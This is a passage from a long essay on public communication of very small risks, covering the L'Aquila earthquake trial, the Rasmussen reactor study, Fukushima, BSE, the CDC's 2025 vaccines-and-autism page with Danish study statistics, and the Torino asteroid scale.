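Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter, accusing them of giving "inaccurate, incomplete and contradictory" information about the danger, as Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports. The trial court explicitly said that it was not blaming anybody for failing to forecast the earthquake or to evacuate the city. According to Scotti's summary in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, the court reasoned that the information had led victims to stay indoors. When the seven were charged, more than 5,000 scientists signed an open letter to Italy's president, which said that the accused were facing charges for failing to predict an earthquake, something nobody can do. This became the usual version of the story abroad, although it misdescribes the case.

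The indictment therefore named only 29 of the 309 dead, those whose relatives could describe a change of habit after 31 March. On 22 October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven men and sentenced them to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. He ordered them to pay €7.8 million in compensation. In his 943-page written judgment, he held that the experts had consciously and uncritically taken part in Bertolaso's "media operation".

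The appeal court saw the experts' part differently. In November 2014 it acquitted all six of them and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals a year later, and INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a notice from the geophysics institute that Boschi had led, records the finding that for the six men no crime had existed. The same court upheld the conviction of De Bernardinis, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports. (Bertolaso stood trial separately, and a court acquitted him in 2016.)

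So the courts eventually distinguished the experts' analysis from what the public was told. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey thought this was the right result in criminal law, but she told Physics World that scientists still "need to take responsibility for how the information is communicated". None of the experts had publicly contradicted the official who was speaking in their name. Physicists are in a similar position when their press office turns "no risk of any significance" into "pure fiction", though their safety argument is far better.

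A faithful summary might not have helped much either. AFP's *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (2014) cites the American writer David Wolman, who investigated the first trial and thought the convictions unjust. Wolman thinks scientists who hear "improbable" remember that rare events occur, while other people take it to mean "it ain't gonna happen". Engelen feared the opposite, that the public would hear "very small" as a warning. Both can be right, because people in L'Aquila had lived with tremors for months and wanted to be told they could sleep in their beds, whereas many people who had heard of the LHC only through the black-hole story were already picturing the end of the world.

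Whether official reassurances contributed to the deaths also remains in dispute. The families of seven students who died in the earthquake later brought a civil claim. An appeal court found no certain evidence that the reassurances had influenced the students' behaviour, which it called incautious, and left the families with almost €14,000 in legal costs, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*. Vittorini could testify about his own reasons for staying inside, but a court can only guess what the students would have done after a different press conference.

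The 2012 verdict alarmed scientists who advised the Italian government. Luciano Maiani, the physicist who was president of the experts' commission, resigned the next day. He had been director-general of CERN when it commissioned its first safety study of the LHC. Three months after the verdict, officials in Tuscany warned of a possible strong earthquake after a moderate one. Thousands of people spent a winter night outdoors, but no strong earthquake came. A false alarm is what one would expect if fear of prosecution had made officials too cautious, though a single case can't prove that it had. Seismologists have since adopted rules for publishing small, temporary increases in risk.

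### The summary that the regulator disowned

Officials at L'Aquila replaced the experts' words with their own. In the United States, a misleading account of reactor safety appeared in the same volume as the experts' report.

The Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, was the first thorough attempt to calculate how likely a serious accident was at an American nuclear power plant. The study used branching diagrams to map what might go wrong, estimated how often each pump, valve or operator would fail, and combined the results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final version in October 1975 with a press release saying that non-nuclear human activities were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to produce fatal accidents. The release also put the chance of a person living near a plant being killed by a reactor accident at one in five billion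 a year.

The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission called these risk estimates "objective and meaningful". Critics disagreed, including Congressman Morris Udall, who was especially unhappy with the executive summary. The commission then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. On 18 January 1979, after reading the group's report, the commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and said that it no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable (NRC, 1979).

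Lewis's group concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, partly because it lacked data and partly because it could not quantify common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several safety systems at once. A second backup generator, for example, adds little protection if the same flood can reach both. The group couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, so it did not conclude that reactors were more dangerous than the study claimed.

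The group was harsher about the summary, which it said gave readers "misplaced confidence" by conveying too little of how bad an accident could be and how doubtful the numbers were. Lewis told the commission that the summary was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, rather than a real summary of the report, and that nobody should have presented it as part of the study. CERN's safety group did something similar but milder in 2008, when the summary of its review went further than the technical study of black holes it relied on.

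The commission handled the correction well. It sent the criticism to everyone known to have received the original study, and afterward supplied the summary only with the Lewis report and its own statement attached. Staff who compared nuclear power with other dangers had to mention the wide uncertainty and the difficulty of placing much confidence in "estimates that are well below the values set by experience". Every published figure for a collider is an estimate of this kind. The commission also kept what was good in the study and supported wider use of its methods.

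Little of this reached the evening news. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, broadcast the following week, told viewers that the government had admitted some of the reassurance "it had been peddling" was unfounded. It also said that opponents of nuclear power had received a psychological boost. In a letter from the same period, the NRC had to explain that it had not withdrawn its support for the study itself.

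Ten weeks after the statement, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation got out. The accident reflected worse on the summary than on the study, which had warned that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators.

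The accident can't settle whether the study's probabilities were right. The authors had put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 for each year that a reactor runs. American reactors had by then run for roughly 450 reactor-years, so the chance of at least one such accident was

450 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 0.02,

or about 2%. A 2% event is surprising without being incredible, and with only one accident to go on, bad luck and a bad estimate look much the same. President Carter's commission on the accident was more interested in attitudes. It found that the belief that plants were safe enough had hardened over the years into a conviction, and recommended that the industry start from the opposite assumption, that nuclear power is potentially dangerous.

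### "Simply unthinkable"

For decades, Japan's nuclear industry and its regulators told towns near the plants that a severe accident could not happen. Japanese critics call this belief *anzen shinwa*, the safety myth.

In 2002 a government panel of seismologists estimated a 20% chance of a great, tsunami-causing earthquake within 30 years somewhere along the trench off Japan's north-eastern coast. In 2008 engineers working for the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) used the panel's work to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. TEPCO had prepared the plant for a wave of about six metres. Managers asked for further study and did not build a higher wall.

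On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9 cut the plant's connection to the power grid, and a tsunami about as high as the one in the calculation flooded the site. The flood left only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators working. This was the kind of common-cause failure that Lewis's group had said nobody could quantify. Without power to cool them, three reactors melted down.

In July 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported that the Fukushima nuclear accident was "manmade" and that the plant's operator, the regulators and the government had all failed to take basic precautions. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report, its director-general, Yukiya Amano, wrote that people in Japan had widely assumed an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable". Operators accepted this assumption and neither the regulators nor the government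 challenged it, he wrote, so Japan was not sufficiently prepared.

The assumption directly affected the rules. Under a 1990 safety guideline, designers did not need to consider a long loss of all electric power, on the grounds that somebody would soon repair the lines or the generators. At Fukushima the repair took more than a week. In 2006 the regulator resisted larger emergency zones around the plants, partly because they would make residents anxious. Hospitals had no workable plans for the evacuation, and by the commission's count at least 60 patients died during or soon after it.

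In 2012, an internal reform group at TEPCO admitted that managers had feared new measures against severe accidents would suggest to local people that the existing plants were unsafe. The experiments on mobile-phone masts described earlier imply that this fear was realistic, since people read precautions as a sign of danger. But a company that has promised absolute safety can hardly send that signal, so it ends up forgoing measures that would make the plant safer in order to protect its promise.

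Money and weak regulation are also plausible explanations. A higher wall would have been expensive, and the regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. TEPCO's admission came from new managers trying to distance themselves from their predecessors. In 2019 judges in Tokyo acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence because they did not think the 2002 forecast was reliable enough to have obliged the company to shut the plant down, and higher courts let the acquittals stand. Still, the 1990 guideline and the dispute over emergency zones predate the accident, so neither was an attempt to excuse it.

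### What happened to trust

The Phillips inquiry concluded that people felt betrayed in March 1996 and that BSE had damaged confidence in official statements about risk. Commentators have repeated this ever since, usually as the leading example of how speakers lose trust when a statement proves false or stronger than its evidence. Few measurements of this loss of trust exist, and their results are more complicated than the inquiry's conclusion.

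The polling company MORI has regularly asked British adults whether they trust various professions to tell the truth. In 1993, three years before Dorrell's announcement, 11% trusted government ministers. In 1997, the year after it, 12% did. By 1999, after a change of government, the figure had risen to 23%. The polls show no loss of trust in ministers from BSE, probably because so few people trusted them to begin with. MORI first asked about scientists in 1997, when 63% of people trusted them, so there is no figure from before the announcement. Because the question was about telling the truth in general, the polls may also have missed a loss of trust in what ministers say about food.

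Britons bought about 40% less beef immediately after the minister announced that BSE had probably killed people, but most of them returned to it within a few years. The drop in sales does not measure distrust, because a shopper who avoided beef may have distrusted the minister or may have believed the announcement completely.

In a roughly comparable case, the German government had long presented German beef as free of BSE, until tests found the first infected German-born cow in November 2000. Beef sales fell by roughly half, more than in Britain, and two federal ministers resigned within weeks, although nobody in Germany is known to have died of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the human form of BSE. The reaction may have been so strong because the German government's denial had been more absolute than Britain's. It may equally have been because Europeans had by then watched young people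 die of the disease on television.

The best figures come from Japan. In surveys that the science ministry published in 2012, between 76% and 85% of people considered scientists' statements trustworthy or fairly trustworthy before the Fukushima disaster, compared with about two-thirds afterwards. The share who gave the firmest answer fell from between 12% and 15% to about 6%. Scientists as a whole lost trust, as Calogero had predicted when he warned that candid scientists would lose credibility along with the others.

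Even so, the surveys can't separate the effect of the old assurances from everything else that happened in March 2011. Seismologists had not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake there. Radiation experts then argued publicly about what dose was safe for children, and TEPCO took two months to confirm that the reactors had melted down. A country that had been told candidly about a small risk might also have trusted its scientists less after three meltdowns. Isolating the effect would require a similar disaster without the promises. Batteux and colleagues made that comparison in a trial with an imaginary vaccine, and the confident announcement reduced trust only moderately more than the cautious one did.

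The evidence from L'Aquila is mostly testimony like Vittorini's. It is powerful, but it comes from bereaved people, whose trust would be hard to keep after any disaster officials had discussed in advance.

### What carries over to a collider

These cases cannot show how often experts are wrong when they say "no danger", because inquiries investigate the assurances that failed. They don't examine the many earthquake swarms in which an official told people to stay calm and no major earthquake followed. The cases therefore don't support the argument, sometimes made, that such assurances are often wrong and so may be wrong about colliders.

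These hazards also differed from a collider disaster because they were known to happen. An earthquake had destroyed L'Aquila before, cattle were dying of BSE, and tsunamis had struck Japan's coast throughout its history. Officials were denying that a known hazard would occur in a particular place, at a particular time, or in people. With a collider, the question is whether the feared event can happen anywhere. Given L'Aquila's history, no seismologist could believe there was "no danger", but a physicist who says the same of black holes from a collider may only be repeating what the astronomical evidence supports.

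Much of the harm came from what people did after hearing the assurance. Families slept indoors, inspectors and abattoir workers became less careful, and TEPCO did not raise its wall. People living near CERN in 2008 had no similar way to protect themselves, because nobody could escape the destruction of the Earth. A false "zero" might therefore have left them no less safe than a candid answer.

In Britain and Japan, the officials who gave the assurances came to rely on them themselves, and this is the danger a laboratory could most easily share. A physicist who has told the press for years that the risk is zero may find it awkward to ask for money to study it. CERN seems to have avoided this problem. It published a safety study in 2003 and a much stronger case in 2008, even while its officials were telling reporters that there was nothing to study, though by 2008 it was also under pressure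 from lawsuits and an internet campaign.

The last difference is that British ministers, Italian officials and Japanese engineers all had to face survivors who had believed them. A collider disaster would leave no survivors, so a laboratory can lose trust only while no disaster has happened. The closest precedent is the American regulator's statement of January 1979. No reactor had failed, but outside experts had read the whole report and found that the summary did not match it. Three Mile Island came ten weeks later and made it impossible to tell how much trust the regulator had lost, or perhaps gained, by making the correction.

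## Vaccines and autism: what "not ruled out" tells the public

Officials in Britain, Italy and Japan had promised more safety than their evidence supported. In November 2025, by contrast, the CDC, the American public-health agency, withdrew its years-old assurance to parents that vaccines do not cause autism. It said studies had never ruled out the possibility that they do.

The fear that vaccines cause autism goes back to a 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, since retracted, about the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The CDC's earlier web page, quoted by Good Morning America, stated that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". The agency replaced that page on 19 November 2025. In *Autism and Vaccines*, it now says the statement that vaccines do not cause autism is not based on evidence, because "studies have not ruled out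 the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism".

The agency justifies the change by citing the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the objectivity and integrity of what they publish. It also says that health agencies had spread the old statement "to prevent vaccine hesitancy". This amounts to accusing its own former staff of choosing words for their effect on the public, much as Calogero had accused physicists in 2000. A health department spokesman told Bloomberg Law that the change was "gold standard, evidence-based science". The department's head, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had campaigned against vaccines for years before taking office.

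### A heading with an asterisk

The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed on the page, with an asterisk. In the footnote, quoted by the Washington news site NOTUS, the agency explained that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair was Bill Cassidy, a doctor and Republican who had voted for Kennedy's appointment only after receiving assurances about vaccine policy. Parents therefore read a denial, then a statement that the denial had no basis in evidence, and then a note that it was there for political reasons.

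In July 2026, while Cassidy was deciding whether to support a new CDC director, Erica Schwartz, the agency deleted the reference to him. NOTUS's *Senate Committee Advances Trump's CDC Picks After Bill Cassidy Relents* reports that the footnote now begins "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism". The statement is true, but parents who see it attached to that heading may well wonder whether vaccines are among the causes. Cassidy called the edit a "sign of good faith" and backed Schwartz. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that he still thought the page would "frighten some parents from doing the right thing".

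The Senate confirmed Schwartz in early August. Days later President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines and publicly blamed them for the rise in autism, although the order does not mention autism directly. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy's research into the causes of autism had missed its deadline without producing evidence of a link to vaccines. In September the "not ruled out" sentence was still at the top of the CDC's page, and by early December no news organisation appeared to have reported a further change.

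### What 657,000 children can show

Physicists who call a strangelet disaster impossible can appeal to a theory in which dangerous strangelets do not exist. Nobody understands autism well enough to make that kind of argument about vaccines. Epidemiologists instead have to count cases in different groups and work out how large an effect they could have missed.

Hviid, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, used national registers to follow 657,461 children born in Denmark from 1999 to 2010. About 95% received the MMR vaccine, and psychiatrists diagnosed autism in 6,517 of the children, or about 1%. The researchers calculated a hazard ratio, which is the rate of new diagnoses among vaccinated children divided by the rate among unvaccinated children of the same age. A ratio of 1 means no difference. After adjusting for factors that affect the chance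 of a diagnosis, such as sex, year of birth and the parents' ages, they got 0.93, which means the rate was slightly lower among vaccinated children.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, which allows for chance, ran from 0.85 to 1.02. If chance is the only source of error, 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true value. The top end is a risk bound, because an increase in autism of more than about 2% would be hard to reconcile with the Danish data. Since about 1% of the children had a diagnosis, a 2% increase would be roughly one extra case for every 5,000 vaccinated children.

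More data would lower this bound but never bring it to zero. The interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of children, so halving its width takes four times as many. If the vaccine has no effect, a study of this size will typically give an interval from about 0.91 to 1.10. Narrowing that to 0.99–1.01 would take about 83 times as many children, or a thousand years of Danish births. Even then, a critic could say that nobody had ruled out an increase of half a per cent.

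The bound also depends on which children are being considered. Hviid and his co-authors analysed children with an autistic brother or sister separately, and they also report an earlier Danish study with far fewer cases.

| Comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated children | Hazard ratio | 95% interval | Largest increase within the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study, 537,303 children (autistic disorder only) | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.24 | 24% |
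| 2019 study, all children | 0.93 | 0.85 to 1.02 | 2% |
| 2019 study, children with an autistic sibling | 1.15 | 0.71 to 1.87 | 87% |

When the 2019 study began, only 838 of the children in it had an autistic sibling, so the researchers could rule out only much larger increases in autism risk for them than for children overall. A doctor advising such a family can honestly say that the study found no clear increase, but not that it would have detected a small one.

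None of these intervals accounts for bias. Parents choose whether to vaccinate, and those who already have an autistic child may be less willing to. In the Danish data, 9% of children with an autistic sibling had missed the vaccine, against 5% overall. This pattern would leave slightly more children predisposed to autism in the unvaccinated group, and the vaccine would look safer than it is unless researchers adjusted for it. Hviid and colleagues adjusted for family history, but they could not adjust for differences that the registers don't record.

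They wrote in the journal that their study "strongly supports" the conclusion that the vaccine does not increase the risk. In an email quoted in WHYY's *A large study provides more evidence that MMR vaccines don't cause autism*, Hviid wrote more simply that "MMR does not cause autism." CERN's language also became firmer by the time it reached the press, but here Hviid, who had calculated the bound, chose the plain words himself, and readers could check them against the interval in the paper.

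### Aluminium and the search for exceptions

In July 2025 Hviid's group published a larger study in the same journal, with Niklas Andersson as lead author, on the aluminium salts that manufacturers add to several vaccines to strengthen the immune response. The researchers followed about 1.2 million Danish children and tested whether those who had received more aluminium from vaccines by the age of two had higher rates of 50 chronic conditions. For neurodevelopmental disorders as a group, which include autism, the hazard ratio was 0.93 for each extra milligram of aluminium, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 0.97. Andersson and his colleagues concluded that their results were inconsistent with moderate or large increases in most of the conditions, but they could not exclude small ones, especially for rarer disorders.

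Kennedy demanded that the journal retract the paper, objecting among other things that it had no unvaccinated comparison group. Hviid replied that only about 2% of Danish children are unvaccinated, too few for a useful comparison, and the journal refused to retract it. The objection has some merit, because comparing larger and smaller doses would miss a harm that is just as great at the smallest dose. But most toxic effects grow with the dose, and the study was well suited to finding those.

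The CDC makes a different criticism. It accepts that the Danish researchers reported no increased risk, but points to a figure in their supplementary tables. Among children born between 2007 and 2018, each extra milligram was associated with a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome, a diagnosis on the autism spectrum. The increase is statistically significant, meaning that its 95% interval lies wholly above 1. But about one such comparison in forty will show a false increase by chance, and 50 conditions split by period of birth give well over forty comparisons. Although nobody recommends the MMR vaccine to prevent autism in girls, the MMR study found a statistically significant difference in the opposite direction, with 21% fewer autism diagnoses among vaccinated girls than unvaccinated girls.

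The agency says only that such findings warrant further investigation, which is reasonable. But parents who don't know how many comparisons the researchers made will take the 67% figure for a discovery.

The main aluminium result is also slightly suspicious because its interval lies wholly below 1, which would suggest that aluminium protected children. More likely, families whose children received every dose on time differed from other families in some way the registers did not record. If bias can produce a false decrease of 7%, it could also hide a real increase of a few per cent, so the 2% bound for MMR is probably a little too tight.

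### The same words for strong and weak evidence

Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, told CNN that nobody can do "a scientific study to show that something does not cause something else". "Not ruled out" therefore applies to every study that looks for a harm and finds none, whether it followed 60 children or 657,000. The CDC could also have written that studies have not ruled out the possibility that MMR prevents autism, and the Danish interval includes a larger possible benefit (up to 15% fewer cases) than possible harm.

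The phrase also applies to questions that researchers have hardly studied, and the CDC has its best evidence on one of these. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, called the evidence on autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link. The institute found only one study, which reported an association, and gave it no weight because it used a passive reporting system and had no unvaccinated comparison group. Federal reviews in 2014 and 2021 did not change this conclusion. Further down its page, the CDC acknowledges that the reviews found no association between MMR and autism, with a high strength of evidence. Readers who see only the opening lines cannot tell the barely studied question from the well-studied one, or notice that "infant vaccines" excludes MMR, which children receive after their first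 birthday.

The agency overstates its case when it says that no studies support the claim that infant vaccines do not cause autism. Danish children receive much of their vaccine aluminium from infant shots, so the aluminium study is directly relevant to those shots. In the MMR study, 11,571 children had received none of Denmark's combined infant shots when the study began. Their autism rate was slightly higher than that of children who had received the shots, with a ratio of 1.17 and an interval from 0.98 to 1.38. This is weak evidence, because the ratio is unadjusted and the study was designed for another purpose, but one would expect a ratio below 1 if those shots caused much autism.

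The CDC has also been careless with evidence for a link. Its page, which the agency had rewritten citing data quality, describes a study that found a threefold risk of autism after early hepatitis B vaccination. NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reports that the publisher retracted that study in May 2026 because of "fundamental methodological flaws". The CDC edited the page in July but left the description in, and it was still there in September.

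Many parents want to know whether vaccines explain the rise in autism, and an upper bound on the risk can answer that. American diagnoses have increased about fivefold since 2000. MMR could not account for this even if it raised the risk by 24%, the top of the earlier study's interval, let alone by 2%. A more informative sentence than either of the agency's would be: "Studies of over a million children have found no sign that MMR causes autism, and they would have detected an effect anywhere near large enough to explain the rise." The agency could have added that there are fewer studies of the infant vaccines, and that the large Danish one had a similar result.

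### What doctors said and what polls can show

Medical societies mostly answered with flat statements. The American Medical Association said that decades of studies show "no link", and the Infectious Diseases Society of America called the change "reckless and harmful". AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC's Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) said that research had "repeatedly confirmed there is no causal link". These statements summarise the evidence fairly, but they responded to the charge that nobody had proved there is no link by repeating that there is none. Few parents will have learned from them how small an effect the studies could have detected.

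A survey soon after the change, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC*, suggests that people found the societies more persuasive than the CDC, but it does not show how much the new page contributed to that. In Böhm's experiment, the new wording made people more worried about side effects, and Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026) reports that the old wording tended to ease their doubts.

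National polls show less change. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) reported that 63% of adults in April 2025 had heard the claim that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism. By June 2026 the figure was 66%, and KFF (2026) found that fewer than one in ten adults firmly believed any of the vaccine myths it asked about. Most people have probably never opened the CDC's page, so a small change is unsurprising.

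Nobody can separate the effect of one web page on vaccination and trust from the effects of other events. Childhood vaccination rates and trust in the CDC have continued to fall, but both declines began before November 2025. Kennedy had already replaced the agency's vaccine advisers in June 2025, and early in 2026 the agency cut back its recommendations. Meanwhile, measles sickened nearly 1,000 people in South Carolina, which may have persuaded some parents to vaccinate.

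### Whether the flat denial invited the challenge

Someone who distrusts absolute statements could blame the old page's wording for what happened to it. "There is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism" covers every vaccine, but the strongest evidence concerned MMR. A hostile official therefore needed only to find the vaccine with the weakest evidence and quote the Institute of Medicine. The agency could also correctly point out that its predecessors knew of the gap but left it out of the sentence parents were most likely to read.

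Saying flatly that vaccines do not cause autism had also become a test of loyalty. CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee* reports that Casey Means, Trump's nominee for surgeon general, refused to say so definitively, and that the administration later withdrew the nomination. In a hearing like that, a scientist's ordinary caution about proving a negative would have sounded like support for Kennedy.

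More careful wording probably wouldn't have saved the page, because a health secretary determined to change the message would probably have found grounds in any text. Andersson and his colleagues said exactly what they could not exclude, and Kennedy still demanded a retraction. On its new page, the CDC also dismisses the MMR studies, which reported confidence intervals and limitations, because observational studies "cannot prove causation".

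But more careful wording on the old page would have made the new page easier to rebut. If the old page had told parents how large an effect the studies would have detected, "not ruled out" would not have contradicted it, and the agency would have had to explain which of those studies was wrong.

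## Rules other fields use for very small risks

The CDC could replace "no link" with "not ruled out" overnight partly because nobody had set how much evidence either phrase requires. Astronomers, seismologists, climate scientists and food regulators regularly have to describe small chances, and most of them have agreed on rules for what they may say, usually after an embarrassment.

### Asteroids and a zero with a definition

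In March 1998 astronomers announced that a large asteroid, 1997 XF11, would pass very near the Earth in 2028 and that they could not exclude a collision. A day later, colleagues found the asteroid on photographs from 1990, which gave a better orbit and showed that it would miss by almost a million kilometres. The day after that, the *New York Post* still ran the headline "Kiss your asteroid goodbye". MIT News' *MIT researcher creates scale to assess Earth-asteroid close encounters* describes how Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist who had been working on a hazard scale for five years, hoped to prevent more coverage of this kind. In 1999 the International Astronomical Union adopted his scale at a workshop in Turin, or Torino in Italian. NASA publishes the current wording, which comes to this:

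| Torino level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The chance of a collision is zero or "effectively zero", or the object is too small to do damage |
| 1 | A routine discovery that gives the public no cause for concern |
| 2 | A somewhat close pass that deserves astronomers' attention, with a collision very unlikely |
| 3–4 | A chance of 1% or more of local (3) or regional (4) destruction |
| 5–7 | A serious but still uncertain threat, from regional devastation to global catastrophe |
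| 8–10 | A certain collision, with local, regional or global effects |

Astronomers can therefore say "zero" without claiming that a collision is impossible, and anyone can look up what they mean. The limit depends on the size of the object. In *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, Binzel matched level 1 to the chance that some object of the same size will hit the Earth in a given year, and level 0 lies below that. According to NASA, impacts that cause local destruction happen once every 50 to several thousand years, while those that could threaten civilisation happen once every 100,000 years or less often. A chance of one in 10,000 might therefore count as zero for a rock that could wreck a town, but not for one that could end civilisation. Borel similarly set lower limits when the stakes were higher.

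Astronomers use the natural rate of asteroid impacts to decide which objects deserve attention. Kent's objection to using impacts as a yardstick for man-made risks doesn't apply here, because astronomers are assessing a natural risk.

The first version of the scale still frightened people. Binzel had labelled level 1 "events meriting careful monitoring". In *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (Rayl, 2005), he explains that astronomers read this as a reminder to keep tracking an object with a small chance of hitting Earth, while the public concluded that scientists were worried. Wilczek's phrase "respectable possibility" caused the same misunderstanding in 1999. Binzel and dozens of colleagues rewrote the labels, so that level 1 became "a routine discovery" and levels 2 to 4 went from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers". They did not change the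 calculations (MIT News, *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*).

Some astronomers would have preferred to say nothing until they were sure, and one episode supports their view. In 2002 a reporter found calculations about the asteroid 2002 NT7 on a NASA website and spread the story that it was on course to hit the Earth in 2019. Within days, new observations ruled this out. But the episode also shows why silence is hard to keep up, since astronomers need to share their data to calculate orbits more accurately. The union's working group decided to publish whatever it knew after a few days of checking. Rayl quotes Binzel's complaint that when a 1 in 50 chance later disappears, many reporters will write that astronomers made a mistake.

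Benny Peiser, a British researcher, thought the scale had a more basic problem than its wording. In *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, he argues that it flags objects before anyone has good enough data on their orbits, and that the reliability of the data matters more to the public than the probability of impact or the object's size. His criticism resembles Kent's doubt about probabilities published without a statement of confidence in the assumptions.

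### Why the chance of an impact rises before it falls

In December 2024, astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. By late January 2025 they put its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 above 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, sends out a formal notice. The European Space Agency's announcement *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* says this was the network's first such notice. On 18 February the chance reached 3.1%, or 1 in 32, and the asteroid was at level 3 on the Torino scale. Five days later the chance had fallen to 1 in 20,000. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* compares the energy the asteroid could have released over a city to that of several atomic bombs.

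To someone following the news, a figure that climbs for three weeks looks like a danger that is growing. But the asteroid had not changed course. A few weeks of observations show fairly well which path an asteroid will follow, but much less well how far along that path it will be on a given day years later. Its possible positions on that day form a long, thin line in space. If the Earth lies on the line, and every point on it is equally likely, the chance of an impact is roughly the Earth's width divided by the line's length. The Earth is 12,700 kilometres wide, so a line of 1,270,000 kilometres gives a chance of 1%. Better measurements shorten the line. If they cut it to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance becomes

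12,700 ÷ 410,000 ≈ 0.031, or 3.1%.

With more measurements, the line usually shrinks until the Earth is beyond one end, and the chance drops to almost nothing. In real calculations, positions near the middle of the line are more likely than those near the ends, so the chance falls over days rather than all at once. In Science News Explores' *Killers from Outer Space*, Binzel compares this to a spectator who thinks a baseball coming off the bat is heading for his face, then watches it go foul.

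The rise is also less alarming than it looks, because new measurements should leave a well-calibrated probability unchanged on average. Suppose the Earth covers 1% of the line of an asteroid's possible positions, and new measurements rule out half the line. The Earth is equally likely to be on the remaining half or the discarded half, so the chance of impact becomes either 2% or zero, which still averages 1%. Out of a hundred asteroids that start at 1%, about 32 should reach 3.1% at some point, and one of those 32 should hit. The climb of 2024 YR4 was therefore ordinary, and a miss was always the most likely outcome.

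*'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4* takes its headline from Binzel's announcement when the chance of impact had fallen to 1 in 20,000. By Kent's arithmetic, that chance is not obviously negligible. If any impact were certain to hit a city of a million people without warning and kill them all, the expected toll would be 50 deaths. But the asteroid was more likely to hit ocean or open country, and people would have had more than seven years to move away. Binzel was also using his own scale correctly, since it rates an object of this size zero even at probabilities well above 1 in 20,000.

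He has used the word more loosely elsewhere. Science News Explores reports that he said a level 0 object has absolutely no chance of ever hitting us. The official definition is weaker, and it also covers small meteors that hit the atmosphere and burn up. So a scientist can turn even a carefully defined zero into a claim of no risk at all when explaining it to the public.

The line of possible positions no longer reached the Earth, but it still crossed the Moon. By the same rough geometry, the 4.3% chance of a lunar impact that astronomers gave in 2025 corresponds to a line about 80,000 kilometres long. The asteroid then became too faint for telescopes on the ground, and most people expected to wait until 2028 to see it again. According to ESA, a team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might just detect it. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule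 Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* reports that the new images cut the uncertainty by a factor of more than 30. The asteroid should pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800.

A NASA caption reproduced by Universe Today now gives the chance of a lunar impact as "zero percent". The predicted path misses the Moon's surface by about 26 times the stated uncertainty. For a miss that large, a bell curve gives a probability of impact with more than 150 zeros after the decimal point. The chance that somebody has made a mistake is far larger, as it was with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰, so nobody should take that figure literally. The astronomers instead published the distance and its margin of error, so readers can see what has been ruled out and how firmly.

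Astronomers' experience also weakens the objection that a probability of a collider disaster only measures physicists' ignorance. An asteroid is already on a path that will either hit Earth or miss, so the probability of an impact only measures astronomers' ignorance too. They publish it anyway, and it is useful because they know how to reduce their ignorance and roughly how long that will take.

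### Earthquakes, where the chance is never zero

After the L'Aquila earthquake, the Italian government asked for international advice on what to tell people when the ground starts shaking. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009) records that Guido Bertolaso appointed the commission's members. Bertolaso was the official who had wanted the experts' meeting to calm the public. The ten scientists, led by the American seismologist Thomas Jordan, published their full report two years later.

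They recommended that governments give the public open, authoritative and regularly updated information about the probability of earthquakes in the near future. If officials speak only when the danger rises, any statement from them is frightening, and until then the public hears only from amateur predictors. The probabilities are nearly always low. Even during an active swarm, the chance of a large earthquake usually stays below 1% a day, though it may be hundreds of times higher than normal.

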